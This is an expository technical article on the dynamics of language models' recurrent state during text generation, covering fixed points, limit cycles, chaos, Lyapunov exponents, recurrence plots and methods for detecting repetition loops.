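# Fixed points, limit cycles and chaos in the recurrent state of language models during text generation

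## The recurrent state and the feedback loop of text generation

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible continuation of a text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words such as "ing". GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To write, the program computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one by some rule, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. A chatbot generates its whole answer with this loop.

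Some language models carry a fixed-size set of numbers, called the recurrent state, from each token to the next. The state holds what the model has kept of the text so far. Each new token changes it, and it largely determines which token is likely to follow. During generation, the model's output becomes its input, so the state and the text affect each other without new outside input. This loop is a dynamical system, which is a set of possible states with a rule that turns each state into the next. Such systems can settle on a single state, repeat a cycle of states, or keep changing irregularly. The state of a language model can also drift to values that never occurred in training. A familiar practical example is a model that repeats one sentence until it reaches the length limit.

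Recurrent states dominated language modelling until the transformer, a 2017 architecture that keeps the whole text available instead of compressing it. They have since returned, mostly in hybrids that combine recurrent and attention layers. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses ordinary attention in every fourth layer and a recurrent state in the others, and the later Qwen3.5 family adopted the same design. *M²RNN* (2026) reports that one attention layer in eight is also common in production models. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear has 20 recurrent layers and 7 attention layers, according to Raschka's *hybrid attention*. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 as essentially the same design scaled up from 48 billion parameters.

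These states are large. In the recurrent models that *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares, each layer's main state holds 262,144 numbers, regardless of how many tokens the model has processed.

### How each token changes the state

Before a token enters the network, the model looks up a list of numbers that stands for it, its embedding. Write x_t for the embedding of the token at step t and h_t for the state after that step. The plain recurrent network computes

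h_t = tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)

Training fixes the matrices W and U and the vector b. W combines the entries of the previous state, U adds the new token's contribution, and tanh keeps every entry of the result between −1 and 1. Another matrix turns h_t into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

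The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, splits its state into a memory c_t and an output h_t. From h_{t-1} and x_t it computes a candidate update g, with entries between −1 and 1, and three gates i, f and o, with entries between 0 and 1. Then

c_t = f ⊙ c_{t-1} + i ⊙ g

h_t = o ⊙ tanh(c_t)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gate f sets how much of each old entry survives, i how much of the candidate gets in, and o how much of the memory shows in the output. The recurrent state is the pair of c_t and h_t, so even the two-unit LSTM that Laurent and von Brecht (2016) analysed in *A Recurrent Neural Network Without Chaos* moves in four dimensions.

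State-space layers, the family to which Mamba belongs, have no curved function around the old state. A Mamba-2 layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, write the update of one head as

h_t = α_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is a vector that the layer computes from its current input, B_t determines where in the state to write it, C_t determines what to read out, and α_t is a number between 0 and 1 that scales down the old state. All four change from token to token. The decay is α_t = exp(−Δ_t exp(A)), where A is a learned constant and Δ_t is a positive step size that depends on the input. A larger step erases more of the old state.

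Starting from an empty state and applying the rule again and again gives a weighted sum of everything the layer has read:

h_t = B_t x_t + α_t B_{t-1} x_{t-1} + α_t α_{t-1} B_{t-2} x_{t-2} + …

If α_t stayed at 0.99, a token would keep 37% of its original weight after 100 further tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000.

Related updates differ mainly in what multiplies the old state. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (Liang and Song, 2026) describes how this changed across the Mamba models. In Mamba-1, each coordinate of the state decays at its own rate. In Mamba-2, all coordinates in a head share one rate, so without new input the head's state shrinks but keeps its direction. Mamba-3 also rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the input. With fixed coefficients and no input, such a pair spirals inward. Rotating a pair is equivalent to multiplying by a complex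 number, and *Mamba-3* (2026) presents the model as the first modern recurrent one with complex-valued transitions. Its developers added them to improve the tracking of changing states, after years in which complex numbers had seemed useless for language. The Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3-Next use one decay rate per head, while Kimi's variant learns a separate rate for every feature channel.

Because a state-space layer has no tanh, the old state enters it only through multiplication when the input sequence is held fixed. The layer by itself can therefore do little more than shrink or rotate the old state and add the input's contribution. More complicated motion has to come from the stack, where a higher layer receives inputs that already depend on the states of the layers below, or from the feedback loop, where the tokens themselves depend on the state.

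### Three different maps

Let F stand for any of these updates, so that F(h, x) is the state that follows h when the input is x. The same F gives three different systems.

| Map | Where the input comes from | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Undriven map | nowhere: the input is zero at every step | h_t = F(h_{t-1}, 0) |
| Driven map | a text from outside | h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t) |
| Closed loop | the token that the model has just emitted | h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), with x_t chosen on the basis of h_{t-1} |

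The undriven map, the driven map and the closed loop are easy to confuse in the literature, partly because papers use the same words for different ones. Laurent and von Brecht set all inputs to zero and study the dynamical system "induced" by the network, which is the undriven map. They do this because outside data can produce essentially any response, and removing it isolates what the architecture does on its own. When they go on to an LSTM in the presence of input, the input is real text from a corpus, so the system is the driven map. *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?* (Vakilipourtakalou and Mou, 2020) also compares networks "with input" and "without input", but its network with input is the closed loop, because it receives the word it has just generated.

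Whether a recurrent network behaves chaotically can depend on where its input comes from. Laurent and von Brecht found that a trained LSTM was chaotic when they cut off its input, but that the same LSTM forgot its starting state when it read real text. Neither result shows how the network would behave while generating text, when each input is a token it has just produced. Without input, the state of a single Mamba-2 head simply shrinks toward zero, because each step only multiplies it by a constant below 1.

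Strictly speaking, the driven map is a sequence of maps, one for each step, and the text determines their order. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou remark in a footnote that when a given sentence supplies the words, no single function leads from h_{t-1} to h_t, because the function changes with every word.

A chat session passes through two of the three cases. The state follows the driven map while the model reads the prompt. The loop closes when the model generates its first token, and from then on the prompt affects a purely recurrent model only through the starting state it produced. Tool use temporarily reopens the loop. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics* (Pakniyat, 2026), a control-theoretic account of language models, treats an agent as a system that switches between generating tokens and waiting for an external tool, whose output then enters the context as a sudden jump.

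Pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text, involves only the driven map. The model conditions on text from the training data, which is called teacher forcing, whereas in generation it conditions on its own tokens. This mismatch is usually called exposure bias (Farid, 2026, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*). Reinforcement learning, which often follows, does train on the model's own output, but only over answers of limited length, so the closed loop can reach states that never occurred in training.

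### Greedy decoding and sampling

Whether the closed loop is a map in the ordinary sense depends on how the program picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. In a plain recurrent network the state then fixes the probabilities, the probabilities fix the token, and the old state and the token together fix the new state. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou write this as

h_t = RNN(h_{t-1}, argmax p(· | h_{t-1}))

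where argmax means the token with the highest probability. The right-hand side contains nothing but h_{t-1}. Generation has become an iterated map: one function, applied over and over to its own result. (If two tokens tie for first place, a fixed rule has to break the tie.)

In state-space models, the readout C_t depends on the latest input as well as on the state, so two runs with identical recurrent states can emit different tokens if the last tokens they read were different. The complete state of the loop is therefore the recurrent state of all layers together with the last token. Greedy decoding is an ordinary map on this complete state.

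The map from one state to the next is discontinuous, though. As long as the same token remains the most probable, a small change in the state produces a small change in the next state, at least for smooth updates like those above. Where two tokens are almost equally probable, a very small change can alter which one is selected, and the original and perturbed runs then receive different inputs.

Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a state has as many possible successors as there are tokens with non-zero probability. This makes the loop a random map, and the sequence of its complete states is a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. The temperature controls how often the draw picks a token other than the most probable one, and greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature goes to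 zero. Fixing the seed of the random number generator makes a sampled run repeatable, but the loop is still a random map because a new random number enters at each step.

We can still ask about long-run behavior after this change, but the questions are different. Farid asks which sets of contexts trap the process and how long it stays in them, rather than where the orbit ends, as one would for a deterministic map.

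### What a transformer carries from token to token

A transformer has no fixed-size state. Its attention layers compare the newest token with all earlier ones, so the next token depends on both the prompt and the output so far. To avoid reprocessing all of this text at every step, the software stores a key vector and a value vector for each token, in each attention head of each layer.

Pakniyat proves that this cache is a state in the strict sense. The new cache is a function of the old cache and the new token, and the logits the model computes from it are identical to those it would get by processing the whole text from the beginning. This holds because each position in a transformer depends only on itself and earlier positions, so appending a token doesn't change the values at earlier positions. The result applies to a context that only grows. When the text exceeds the model's window, which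 is 1,024 tokens in the smallest GPT-2, and the software drops the oldest token, the remaining cached vectors still contain information from that token.

The cache grows by one entry per token, so a transformer cannot return to an earlier state while the text still fits in its window, even if it keeps printing the same word. Farid points out that statements about loops in transformers therefore describe a projection of the state, the most recent tokens. Pakniyat instead defines the state as the last stretch of text that fits in the window. The number of such stretches is astronomical but finite, and greedy decoding is a deterministic map on them.

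Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, track the hidden vector of the newest token at a chosen layer. This vector has a fixed size and is easy to plot, but it is only part of the state. Two texts could produce nearly the same vector and still continue differently because the rest of their caches differ. In a hybrid model, the full state has a fixed-size component in the recurrent layers and a growing one in the attention layers, so measuring one does not determine the other.

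Similar names are also used for a much slower loop, in which an experimenter asks a model to rewrite a text, feeds the result back, and repeats. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) stresses that the visible state of this loop is text, and that the experimenter decides whether each output replaces the previous one, is appended to it, or becomes part of a dialogue. The recurrence is a property of the model and the procedure together, and a cycle in this loop is not evidence of a cycle in the token loop.

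### Recurrence over tokens and over depth

To compute a single token, a language model passes numbers through a stack of layers, twelve in the smallest GPT-2. This is also a sequence of updates, and the word "trajectory" in a paper may refer to it. Jaca and colleagues call the path of one token up through the layers vertical and the path of the newest token's vector across generation steps horizontal. The vertical path has a fixed number of steps, and in an ordinary network each step applies a different map because every layer has its own weights. Concepts that describe long-run behavior therefore fit the vertical path poorly.

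Looped models are an exception, because they apply the same layers to a state several times before emitting each token. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) writes their update as h^(t+1) = Φ(h^(t)), which has the same form as the recurrence of an undriven network. But t counts passes through the layers, during which no text is added. *Solve the Loop* (2026) builds on evidence that this inner state settles for most tokens. The generated text can still be varied when the state settles in this sense.

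### Orbits, attractors and chaos

The terms for long-run behaviour come from the theory of iterated maps. The orbit of a starting state h_0 under a map f is the sequence h_0, f(h_0), f(f(h_0)) and so on. A fixed point is a state that the map sends to itself, and it need not attract other states. For example, the map that squares numbers between 0 and 1 has fixed points at 0 and 1, but every orbit that starts strictly between them moves away from 1 and towards 0.

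An attractor is a set of states such that orbits starting nearby approach it and do not leave. Its basin is the set of all starting states whose orbits approach it. For the squaring map on the nonnegative numbers, 0 is an attractor, and its basin is all the numbers below 1.

A periodic orbit returns to its first state after a fixed number of steps, called its period. It is a limit cycle if nearby orbits also converge to it. For example, the map that sends h to 1 − h returns every state to itself after two steps, but it has no limit cycle because neighbouring orbits stay the same distance apart. Under greedy decoding, a periodic state makes the text periodic. However, the text can also repeat, at least for a while, when the state still changes from one repetition to the next.

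The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how one update changes a small disturbance in the state. At a fixed point, small disturbances die out if the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of the Jacobian's eigenvalues, is below 1. For the squaring map h → h², the Jacobian is 2h, which is 0 at the attracting fixed point and 2 at the repelling one. In a greedy closed loop, the Jacobian describes the update with the emitted token held fixed, so it does not capture the jumps that occur when the token changes. A contraction is a map that brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor.

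A Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two very close orbits separate. If their distance starts at δ, after t steps it is roughly δ·e^(λt), where λ is the largest exponent. If λ is negative, the orbits approach each other. With λ = 0.1 per token, a difference of one ten-millionth would grow to order 1 in about 160 tokens.

Chaos is bounded, non-repeating motion of a deterministic map in which nearby orbits separate exponentially. Researchers differ over the exact definition, as Vakilipourtakalou and Mou acknowledge; theirs requires sensitivity to the starting state and an orbit that never approaches a periodic one. The motion must be bounded to exclude trivial cases such as repeated doubling, which separates nearby numbers exponentially but makes them grow without limit. Discarding the whole-number part after each doubling keeps the numbers between 0 and 1, and the resulting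 map is chaotic. The map must also be deterministic, because two sampled runs of a language model from the same prompt will usually diverge whether or not the network is chaotic.

### A model with one number for a state

A very small model illustrates these notions. It has two tokens, 0 and 1, and its state h is a single number between 0 and 1. If h is below 0.5, the model emits token 1 and the next state is 0.5h + 0.5. Otherwise it emits token 0 and the next state is 0.5h. The threshold represents greedy decoding, with token 1 more probable when h is below 0.5. From h = 0.2, the model emits 1 and moves to 0.6, then emits 0 and moves to 0.3.

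This is a state-space update with α = 0.5, in which token 1 adds 0.5 to the state and token 0 adds nothing. Without input, the undriven map is h → 0.5h. When the tokens x_t come from outside, the driven map is h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + 0.5x_t. If the state starts at 0, it then stores the past tokens as its binary digits, latest first. For example, reading 1, 1, 0 takes the state through 0.5 and 0.75 to 0.375, which is 0.011 in binary.

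In the closed loop, one update halves the distance between two states if both emit the same token. Two nearby states on opposite sides of the threshold emit different tokens, and the update moves them further apart. For example, the state 0.499 emits 1 and goes to 0.7495, while 0.5 emits 0 and goes to 0.25, so one update widens the gap from 0.001 to 0.4995.

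## How fixed points, cycles and chaos are detected

The long-run behaviour of the one-number model is easy to work out by hand. The orbit that began with 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3 continues with 0.65, 0.325 and 0.6625, and approaches a cycle that alternates between 1/3 and 2/3. The state of a trained language model can have millions of entries, so researchers infer its regime from computations with the weights or from recorded runs. Most of their tools come from physics and neuroscience, and text generation violates some of the assumptions behind them.

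### Searching for fixed points

To find an attracting fixed point, it is enough to start in its basin and run the map until the state stops moving. This does not work for saddles, which are fixed points that attract along some directions and repel along others. Saddles matter because they often lie between two basins and influence which attractor a passing orbit reaches. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a search that finds both kinds. With the input held constant, it minimises

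q(h) = ½‖F(h) − h‖²

F(h) − h is the step the network would take from h, so q is half the squared length of that step. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time, where the velocity replaces the step, and noted that the method also works for discrete-time networks.

The search begins at a state recorded while the network was doing its normal task. An optimiser then adjusts h, with the weights fixed, to make q smaller. This lets the search find saddles, because the optimiser moves towards a nearby saddle, where q is smaller, even though the network's own dynamics would usually carry the state away. Since q can have many minima, the researcher repeats the search from hundreds or thousands of starts, discards end points where q is still too large, and merges those that nearly coincide.

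Sussillo and Barak tried this on a network of 1,000 units trained to remember three bits, each of which a brief input pulse could flip. From 600 starting points, they found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the bits, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. As they increased the strength of a pulse from zero, the state came closer to a saddle and then crossed over to the other memory.

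The method has since become standard for recurrent networks that read text. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification* (2019) applied it to an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, and *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) started the search from 10,000 states that its networks had visited while classifying. Starting from visited states keeps the search in the region that the network uses, so for text generation the search should start from states visited while generating text.

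The result also depends on the input because, as *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) points out, a fixed point is always defined for a particular input. These studies of text classifiers set the input to zero, so they describe the undriven map. In a greedy closed loop, a state is a fixed point only if reading some token v leaves it unchanged and the model emits v again from it. In the one-number model, reading token 1 forever leads to h = 1, where the model emits 0, and reading token 0 forever leads to h = 0, where it emits 1. A search with the token held constant would therefore find two fixed points that the closed loop does not have.

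### Slow points and missed points

On a computer, q rarely reaches exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a cut-off, and they have not agreed on a value. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024), which analyses networks that classify user requests, accepts points with q below 10⁻⁸. This is also the default in canns, a Python library with a fixed-point finder. *JEDI* (2026), a method for modelling brain recordings, uses 10⁻¹⁵ for an artificial task and 10⁻⁹ for data from the motor cortex, while *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts* (2023) uses 0.007. These cut-offs are not directly comparable, because some papers halve the squared length and others divide it by the number of units. For a network of 1,000 units, the two results differ by a factor of 500.

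A loose cut-off can misclassify slow points as fixed points. The map h → h + h² + 0.0001 has no fixed point, because every step is at least 0.0001 long. Yet at h = 0, q is 5 × 10⁻⁹, below the common cut-off of 10⁻⁸. An orbit needs about 300 steps to get from −0.1 to 0.1, so a run of 100 tokens in this region could look as if it had stopped. Sussillo and Barak call such a point the ghost of a fixed point, because a small change in the map's parameters would create a real one there.

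They also found a sheet of slow points in a network trained to output the average of its last two input pulses. Only two points were true fixed points. Elsewhere on the sheet, the state drifted so slowly that the drift hardly mattered during a normal trial of about 30 seconds. It became visible when they ran the network for 1,000 seconds. Slow points are good enough for a memory that has to last for one trial. Before claiming that a state has stopped for good, one should continue the minimisation to check that q keeps falling to the limit set by rounding, then run the map from the candidate point for much longer than the original text.

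Some studies rank candidates by speed instead of applying a cut-off. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) sampled 1,000 states from each memory period of a task and kept the 100 slowest points for its stability analysis. Ranking helps when comparing networks, but here it would return 100 points even if a network had no fixed points.

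The search can also miss fixed points. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) compared an approximate search with an exact method on a network known to have 17 fixed points. Using the same number of matrix inversions as the exact method, the approximate search generally did not find all of them. The exact method requires piecewise-linear units and low-rank connections, meaning that only a few combinations of units drive the recurrence. Trained language models don't generally meet these conditions, so a list of their fixed points may be incomplete.

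### Reading the eigenvalues

Close to a fixed point h\*, the map is almost linear. If δ_t is the small distance from h\* at step t, then

δ_{t+1} ≈ J δ_t

where J is the Jacobian at h\*. Along an eigenvector, each step multiplies the disturbance by the eigenvalue λ, which is why stability requires |λ| below 1. Papers on continuous-time networks use a different rule, in which the real part has to be negative, as *Learning fixed points of recurrent neural networks by reparameterizing the network model* (2023) explains. Applying the continuous-time rule to a token-by-token model would give wrong answers: an eigenvalue of 0.9 means decay in discrete time and growth in continuous time.

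A complex pair of eigenvalues makes a disturbance rotate around the fixed point. If J has the pair 0.98·e^{±2πi/7}, the disturbance completes a turn every 7 steps, and each step multiplies its size by 0.98. Its size halves in ln 0.5 / ln 0.98, or about 34 steps, so the state makes almost five turns while its distance from the fixed point falls by half. Over 20 tokens, this orbit would look like a cycle of period 7, although it is converging to a fixed point. *The geometry of integration* converts eigenvalues into time constants with the formula 1/|ln|λ||, which gives 49.5 steps here, the time in which the disturbance falls to 37% of its initial size.

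If |λ| were 1.02 instead of 0.98, the disturbance would spiral outward and double about every 35 steps. Once the state is far enough from the fixed point, the linear approximation fails, and the eigenvalues don't determine whether the orbit ends on a limit cycle, at another fixed point or in chaos. If |λ| is exactly 1, the linear part doesn't determine whether the fixed point is stable. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) mentions this as a theoretical problem that has caused little trouble in practice.

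Sussillo and Barak tested how well linearisation approximated their averaging network. They compared the network's response to an input pulse with that of a set of linear systems, using the system for the nearest slow point at each moment. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new pulse and 0.074 for moving the previous one to its new place in memory. A similar comparison would be a sensible control for any claim about a language model that relies on eigenvalues.

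In large models, the full Jacobian can be too large to store. *Gated DeltaNet-2* gives the size of a single layer's state as 262,144 numbers, so the Jacobian has about 69 billion entries. Programs can avoid storing it by computing only its product with chosen vectors. Jaca and colleagues do this to estimate the strongest stretching in a transformer's attention layers, using 50 rounds of multiplication by the Jacobian and its transpose. This estimates the largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which one application of the Jacobian can stretch a disturbance. Whether disturbances shrink in the long run depends instead on the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. A matrix with both eigenvalues at 0.9 can stretch some disturbances tenfold in the first step and still shrink every disturbance in the long run, so a singular value above 1 does not show that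 a fixed point is unstable.

### Finding a period in tokens and in states

Loops in the output text are much easier to detect. A stretch of text has period p if every token equals the one p places earlier. Detectors try a range of periods and require several repetitions. Farid counts a loop when the last 3k tokens repeat with period k, for any k up to 64. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) requires an exact period of 5 to 40 tokens, repeated at least three times at the end of the output. *ShortOPD* (2026), a method for retraining models after parts have been removed, checks the last 512 tokens for periods of 1 to 10. Its detector compares the text with a shifted copy of itself, so it detects a loop even if the length limit cuts off the final cycle. It also requires the two to match closely at the very end, so a passage that repeats and then ends properly does not count.

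A 23-token sentence repeated until the length limit counts as a loop for the first two detectors but is outside the third's range, so loop rates from different papers are hard to compare. Short periods need more repetitions to count as loops, because three identical tokens in a row are common in ordinary text. When Farid tested a reasoning model, he required the repeated stretch to cover at least 30 tokens, which excluded the zeros of a long number cut off by the token budget.

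A claim about long-run behaviour is safer if the researcher divides the run into three parts. The first is a burn-in, which the researcher discards because the state may still be approaching its attractor. The second is used to find the smallest period that fits (text with period 5 also has periods 10 and 15). The third is a verification window, where the period should predict every token if it is real. These steps detect loops only after they have begun. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) treats predicting them as a separate problem.

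Text can become periodic before the state does. In the one-number model started at 0.2, the tokens alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 from the first step, while the state is still approaching its cycle. The distance between the state and its value two steps earlier is 0.1 at first, then 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125. Farid measures the same quantity in transformers and calls it the return distance. It is the distance between the newest token's final hidden vector and the one a full period earlier, averaged over the cycle and divided by the typical length of the vectors. In GPT-2 its median fell from 0.51 in the first cycle to 0.013 in the twelfth, then stayed near 0.01. Farid attributes the remainder to the growing context, which makes the orbit drift slowly. A recurrent model has no growing context, so its return distance on a true limit cycle should fall to the level of rounding error.

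Recurrent models also allow a stricter test, which checks whether the complete state repeats exactly. The program stores a short fingerprint of the state after every token and, when two fingerprints match, compares the states themselves. If two states in a greedy run are identical bit for bit and the arithmetic is reproducible, the rest of the run has to repeat, which proves that the orbit is periodic. To show that it is also a limit cycle, one has to either disturb the state slightly, without changing any token, and check that it returns to the cycle, or multiply the Jacobians once around the cycle and check that the spectral radius of the product is below 1.

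The term "limit cycle" is sometimes used without such a check. *Architectural Proprioception in State Space Models* (2026) reports that the state cycled in 96.1% of a state-space model's generations instead of converging cleanly, and interprets this as a limit cycle "around an attractor basin", although in the usual terminology a cycle lies inside its basin. A component trained to recognise when the model had finished often responded to the cycling before the model had reached the right answer. Accuracy rose from 51.7% to 73.6% with a second component that detected cycling and blocked the stop signal.

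No finite run can establish that an orbit never repeats. Pakniyat proves that greedy decoding with a bounded context always ends in a cycle, because a deterministic map on finitely many contexts must eventually revisit one. The proof gives no useful limit on how long this can take, since GPT-2's vocabulary and a window of 1,024 tokens allow about 10^4814 full windows. The same argument applies to a recurrent state stored with finite precision. Strictly speaking, no greedy language model on a computer is chaotic forever, so a claim of chaos means that the motion was irregular and sensitive to initial conditions while it was observed.

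### Lyapunov exponents

A fixed point has one Jacobian, but a moving state meets a new one at every step. After t steps a small disturbance δ_0 has become approximately

δ_t ≈ J_t J_{t-1} … J_1 δ_0

The Lyapunov exponents are the average logarithmic growth rates of this product, one for each dimension of the state. Rounding errors prevent us from computing them by simply multiplying the matrices and reading off the rates. Suppose every Jacobian is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 0.5), which doubles disturbances along one direction and halves them along another. After 100 steps, the product contains entries near 10³⁰ and near 10⁻³⁰. Its two columns point in almost the same direction, so ordinary arithmetic with 16 significant digits cannot recover the shrinking rate from its singular values.

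The standard remedy is to make the directions perpendicular again before they become nearly parallel. It uses the QR factorisation, which writes a matrix as the product of Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and R, which has zeros below its diagonal.

1. Run the network for a warm-up period without recording anything.
2. Start with perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of Q.
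3. At each step, update the state, compute the Jacobian J and form the product JQ.
4. Factor JQ into a new Q and an R with positive diagonal entries.
5. Add the logarithm of each diagonal entry of R to a running total.
6. After T steps, divide each total by T.

In the two-dimensional example, R has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal at every step, so the exponents are 0.693 and −0.693. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, give two reasons for the warm-up: the state has to reach its attractor, and the columns of Q have to turn towards the directions corresponding to the exponents. They also point out that the factorisation, the step that takes the most computation, has to be done only often enough to keep the columns distinct.

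*On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020) adapted the method to networks that process data. Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues trained single-layer LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, computed the exponents over 100 steps for each of 10 text sequences, and averaged the results. By the hundredth step the estimates had almost stopped changing, and the computation took about 4% of the training time. These exponents describe the driven map, so if the largest is negative, two copies of the network that start in different states and read the same text end up in nearly the same state. If each copy generated its own text, the two texts would not necessarily converge, because the copies would no longer be reading the same tokens. The theory also assumes that the statistics of the input stay constant over time. A generated text that begins normally and ends in a loop violates this assumption,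 so an average over the whole run describes neither the normal part nor the loop.

A zero Lyapunov exponent has different meanings in continuous and discrete time. *Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance* (Vogt, Zheng and Shlizerman, 2022) associates it with limit cycles. This is correct in continuous time, where a small shift along the cycle neither grows nor shrinks. In discrete time, a limit cycle is a finite set of states, so a state cannot be shifted slightly along it. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz, 2025), which studies discrete-time networks, therefore takes a negative largest exponent as a sign of either a fixed point or a limit cycle. A period test is then needed to distinguish the two.

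Greedy decoding causes a more serious problem, because the Jacobian does not capture the jumps between tokens. In the one-number model, the derivative is 0.5 everywhere except at the threshold, so the exponent is −0.693. But the first update separates the states 0.499 and 0.5, and they never come together again. Both approach the alternation between 1/3 and 2/3, with one near 1/3 whenever the other is near 2/3. So a negative exponent does not guarantee that nearby runs stay together, and two runs that separate permanently are not necessarily chaotic.

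One can also measure the distance between two complete runs, which includes the effect of the jumps. In a chaotic system, the logarithm of this distance should grow linearly, with a slope equal to the largest Lyapunov exponent. The growth stops when the distance is about as large as the attractor, since bounded states cannot move further apart. In the earlier example with an exponent of 0.1, that happened after about 160 tokens, so dividing the total growth by a run length of 1,000 tokens would give 0.016 instead.

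Jaca and colleagues therefore fit only the part before saturation, but in the transformer they studied, exponential growth usually fit even this part poorly because the distance rose in jumps. They rely instead on the first-divergence time, the number of tokens until two runs choose different tokens. It is robust and easy to interpret, but it measures when a threshold is crossed rather than an exponent. Numerical precision also limits how small the initial difference can be. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0005 apart, and smaller disturbances are lost in rounding.

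### Recurrence plots and dimension

A recurrence plot shows when a state returns close to an earlier one. It is a square grid with time on both axes and a dot at (i, j) if the states at steps i and j are closer than a threshold ε. A cycle of period 7 produces long diagonal lines 7 steps apart. Chaotic motion produces many short diagonals, because the orbit follows an earlier stretch of its own path for a while and then leaves it. Independent random states produce mostly isolated dots.

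Determinism is the share of dots in a recurrence plot that lie on diagonal lines. Farid computed it for the final hidden vectors of GPT-2, counting lines of at least two dots. The median over ten prompts was 0.67 at temperature 0.3, 0.32 at 0.9 and 0.17 at 1.6. Nine of the ten runs at 0.3 ended in an exact loop. The frequency spectrum was less informative. It separated loops from the rest, but it was almost flat for both coherent text at 0.9 and incoherent text at 1.6. Despite its name, determinism does not test whether the underlying process is deterministic, and all three groups of runs used random sampling.

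Farid and Jaca and colleagues both adjust the threshold ε so that a fixed share of all pairs, between 3% and 5%, counts as close. This makes plots comparable across layers and distance measures, but even pure noise will then fill a few per cent of the plot with dots. A fixed share can also distort real cycles. In an exact cycle of period 7, about 14% of all pairs coincide, so a 5% limit would exclude most of them once tiny differences decide which pairs are closest. With period 100, only 1% coincide, so the limit would add pairs that are not returns. Regular formatting can also produce misleading patterns. Jaca and colleagues saw stripes and grids in some plots where the model had been writing lists of similarly worded suggestions.

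The correlation dimension uses the same distances to estimate how many dimensions an orbit fills. Let C(ε) be the share of pairs of points closer than ε. Halving ε halves C(ε) if the points lie along a line, and quarters it if they lie on a surface. In general, C(ε) is proportional to ε^D for small ε, so the dimension D is the slope of a plot of log C(ε) against log ε. A chaotic attractor often has a fractional D. A discrete limit cycle has D = 0, because only exact returns remain below a certain distance, so C(ε) stops changing.

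The estimate needs many close pairs, and Engelken and colleagues stress that the amount of data required grows exponentially with the dimension. A grid with only ten points along each direction needs ten billion points in ten dimensions, while a generated answer supplies a few thousand. Jaca and colleagues found that the value depended on the distance measure, and they treat the value as a sign of structure rather than as a precise dimension. States close together in time also bias the estimate, because a slowly changing state stays near its recent values. The usual precaution is to leave out pairs only a few steps apart.

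The dimension can also be estimated from the Lyapunov exponents. To do this, we add the exponents from largest to smallest and stop before the sum becomes negative. If we have added k exponents, the Lyapunov dimension is k plus their sum divided by the size of the next exponent. For 0.10, −0.04 and −0.12, the first two add up to 0.06, so the dimension is 2 + 0.06/0.12 = 2.5. This method doesn't need close pairs, but it has the same problem with token jumps as the exponents themselves. Xie and colleagues compare it with the participation ratio, which estimates how many perpendicular directions carry much of the variance. This ratio can be too high for curved shapes. For steady motion around a circle it is 2, although a circle is a one-dimensional curve.

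### Projections and angles

Researchers usually plot hidden states in two dimensions, which can hide a drift. For example, a state might have three coordinates, two of which go round a circle of radius 1 every 7 steps while the third increases by 0.001 per step. Over 1,000 steps, each circular coordinate has a variance of 0.5 and the third has a variance of about 0.08. Principal component analysis, the standard method for choosing a projection, keeps the directions with the largest variance, so the plot shows seven fixed dots. The return distance in the full space, measured between states 7 steps apart, reveals the drift because it stays at 0.007 instead of shrinking.

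Cosine similarity can mislead in a similar way because it compares only the directions of two vectors. A state that grows by 1% per step without turning has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with every earlier state, yet after 1,000 steps it is about 21,000 times as long. Conversely, the state of a Mamba-2 head without input shrinks to zero while keeping its direction. Transformers normalise their hidden vectors before using them, and for vectors of equal length, angle and distance carry the same information. Recurrent states are not guaranteed to have equal length, so their norm needs a separate curve, ideally for each layer and head and shown with the range of norms that the model covered at its training length.

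| Regime | Signature | Best test | Commonest false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | The whole state stops changing | q falls to rounding level, the emitted token stays the same, and small disturbances die out | A slow point, or a state whose direction is constant while its norm changes |
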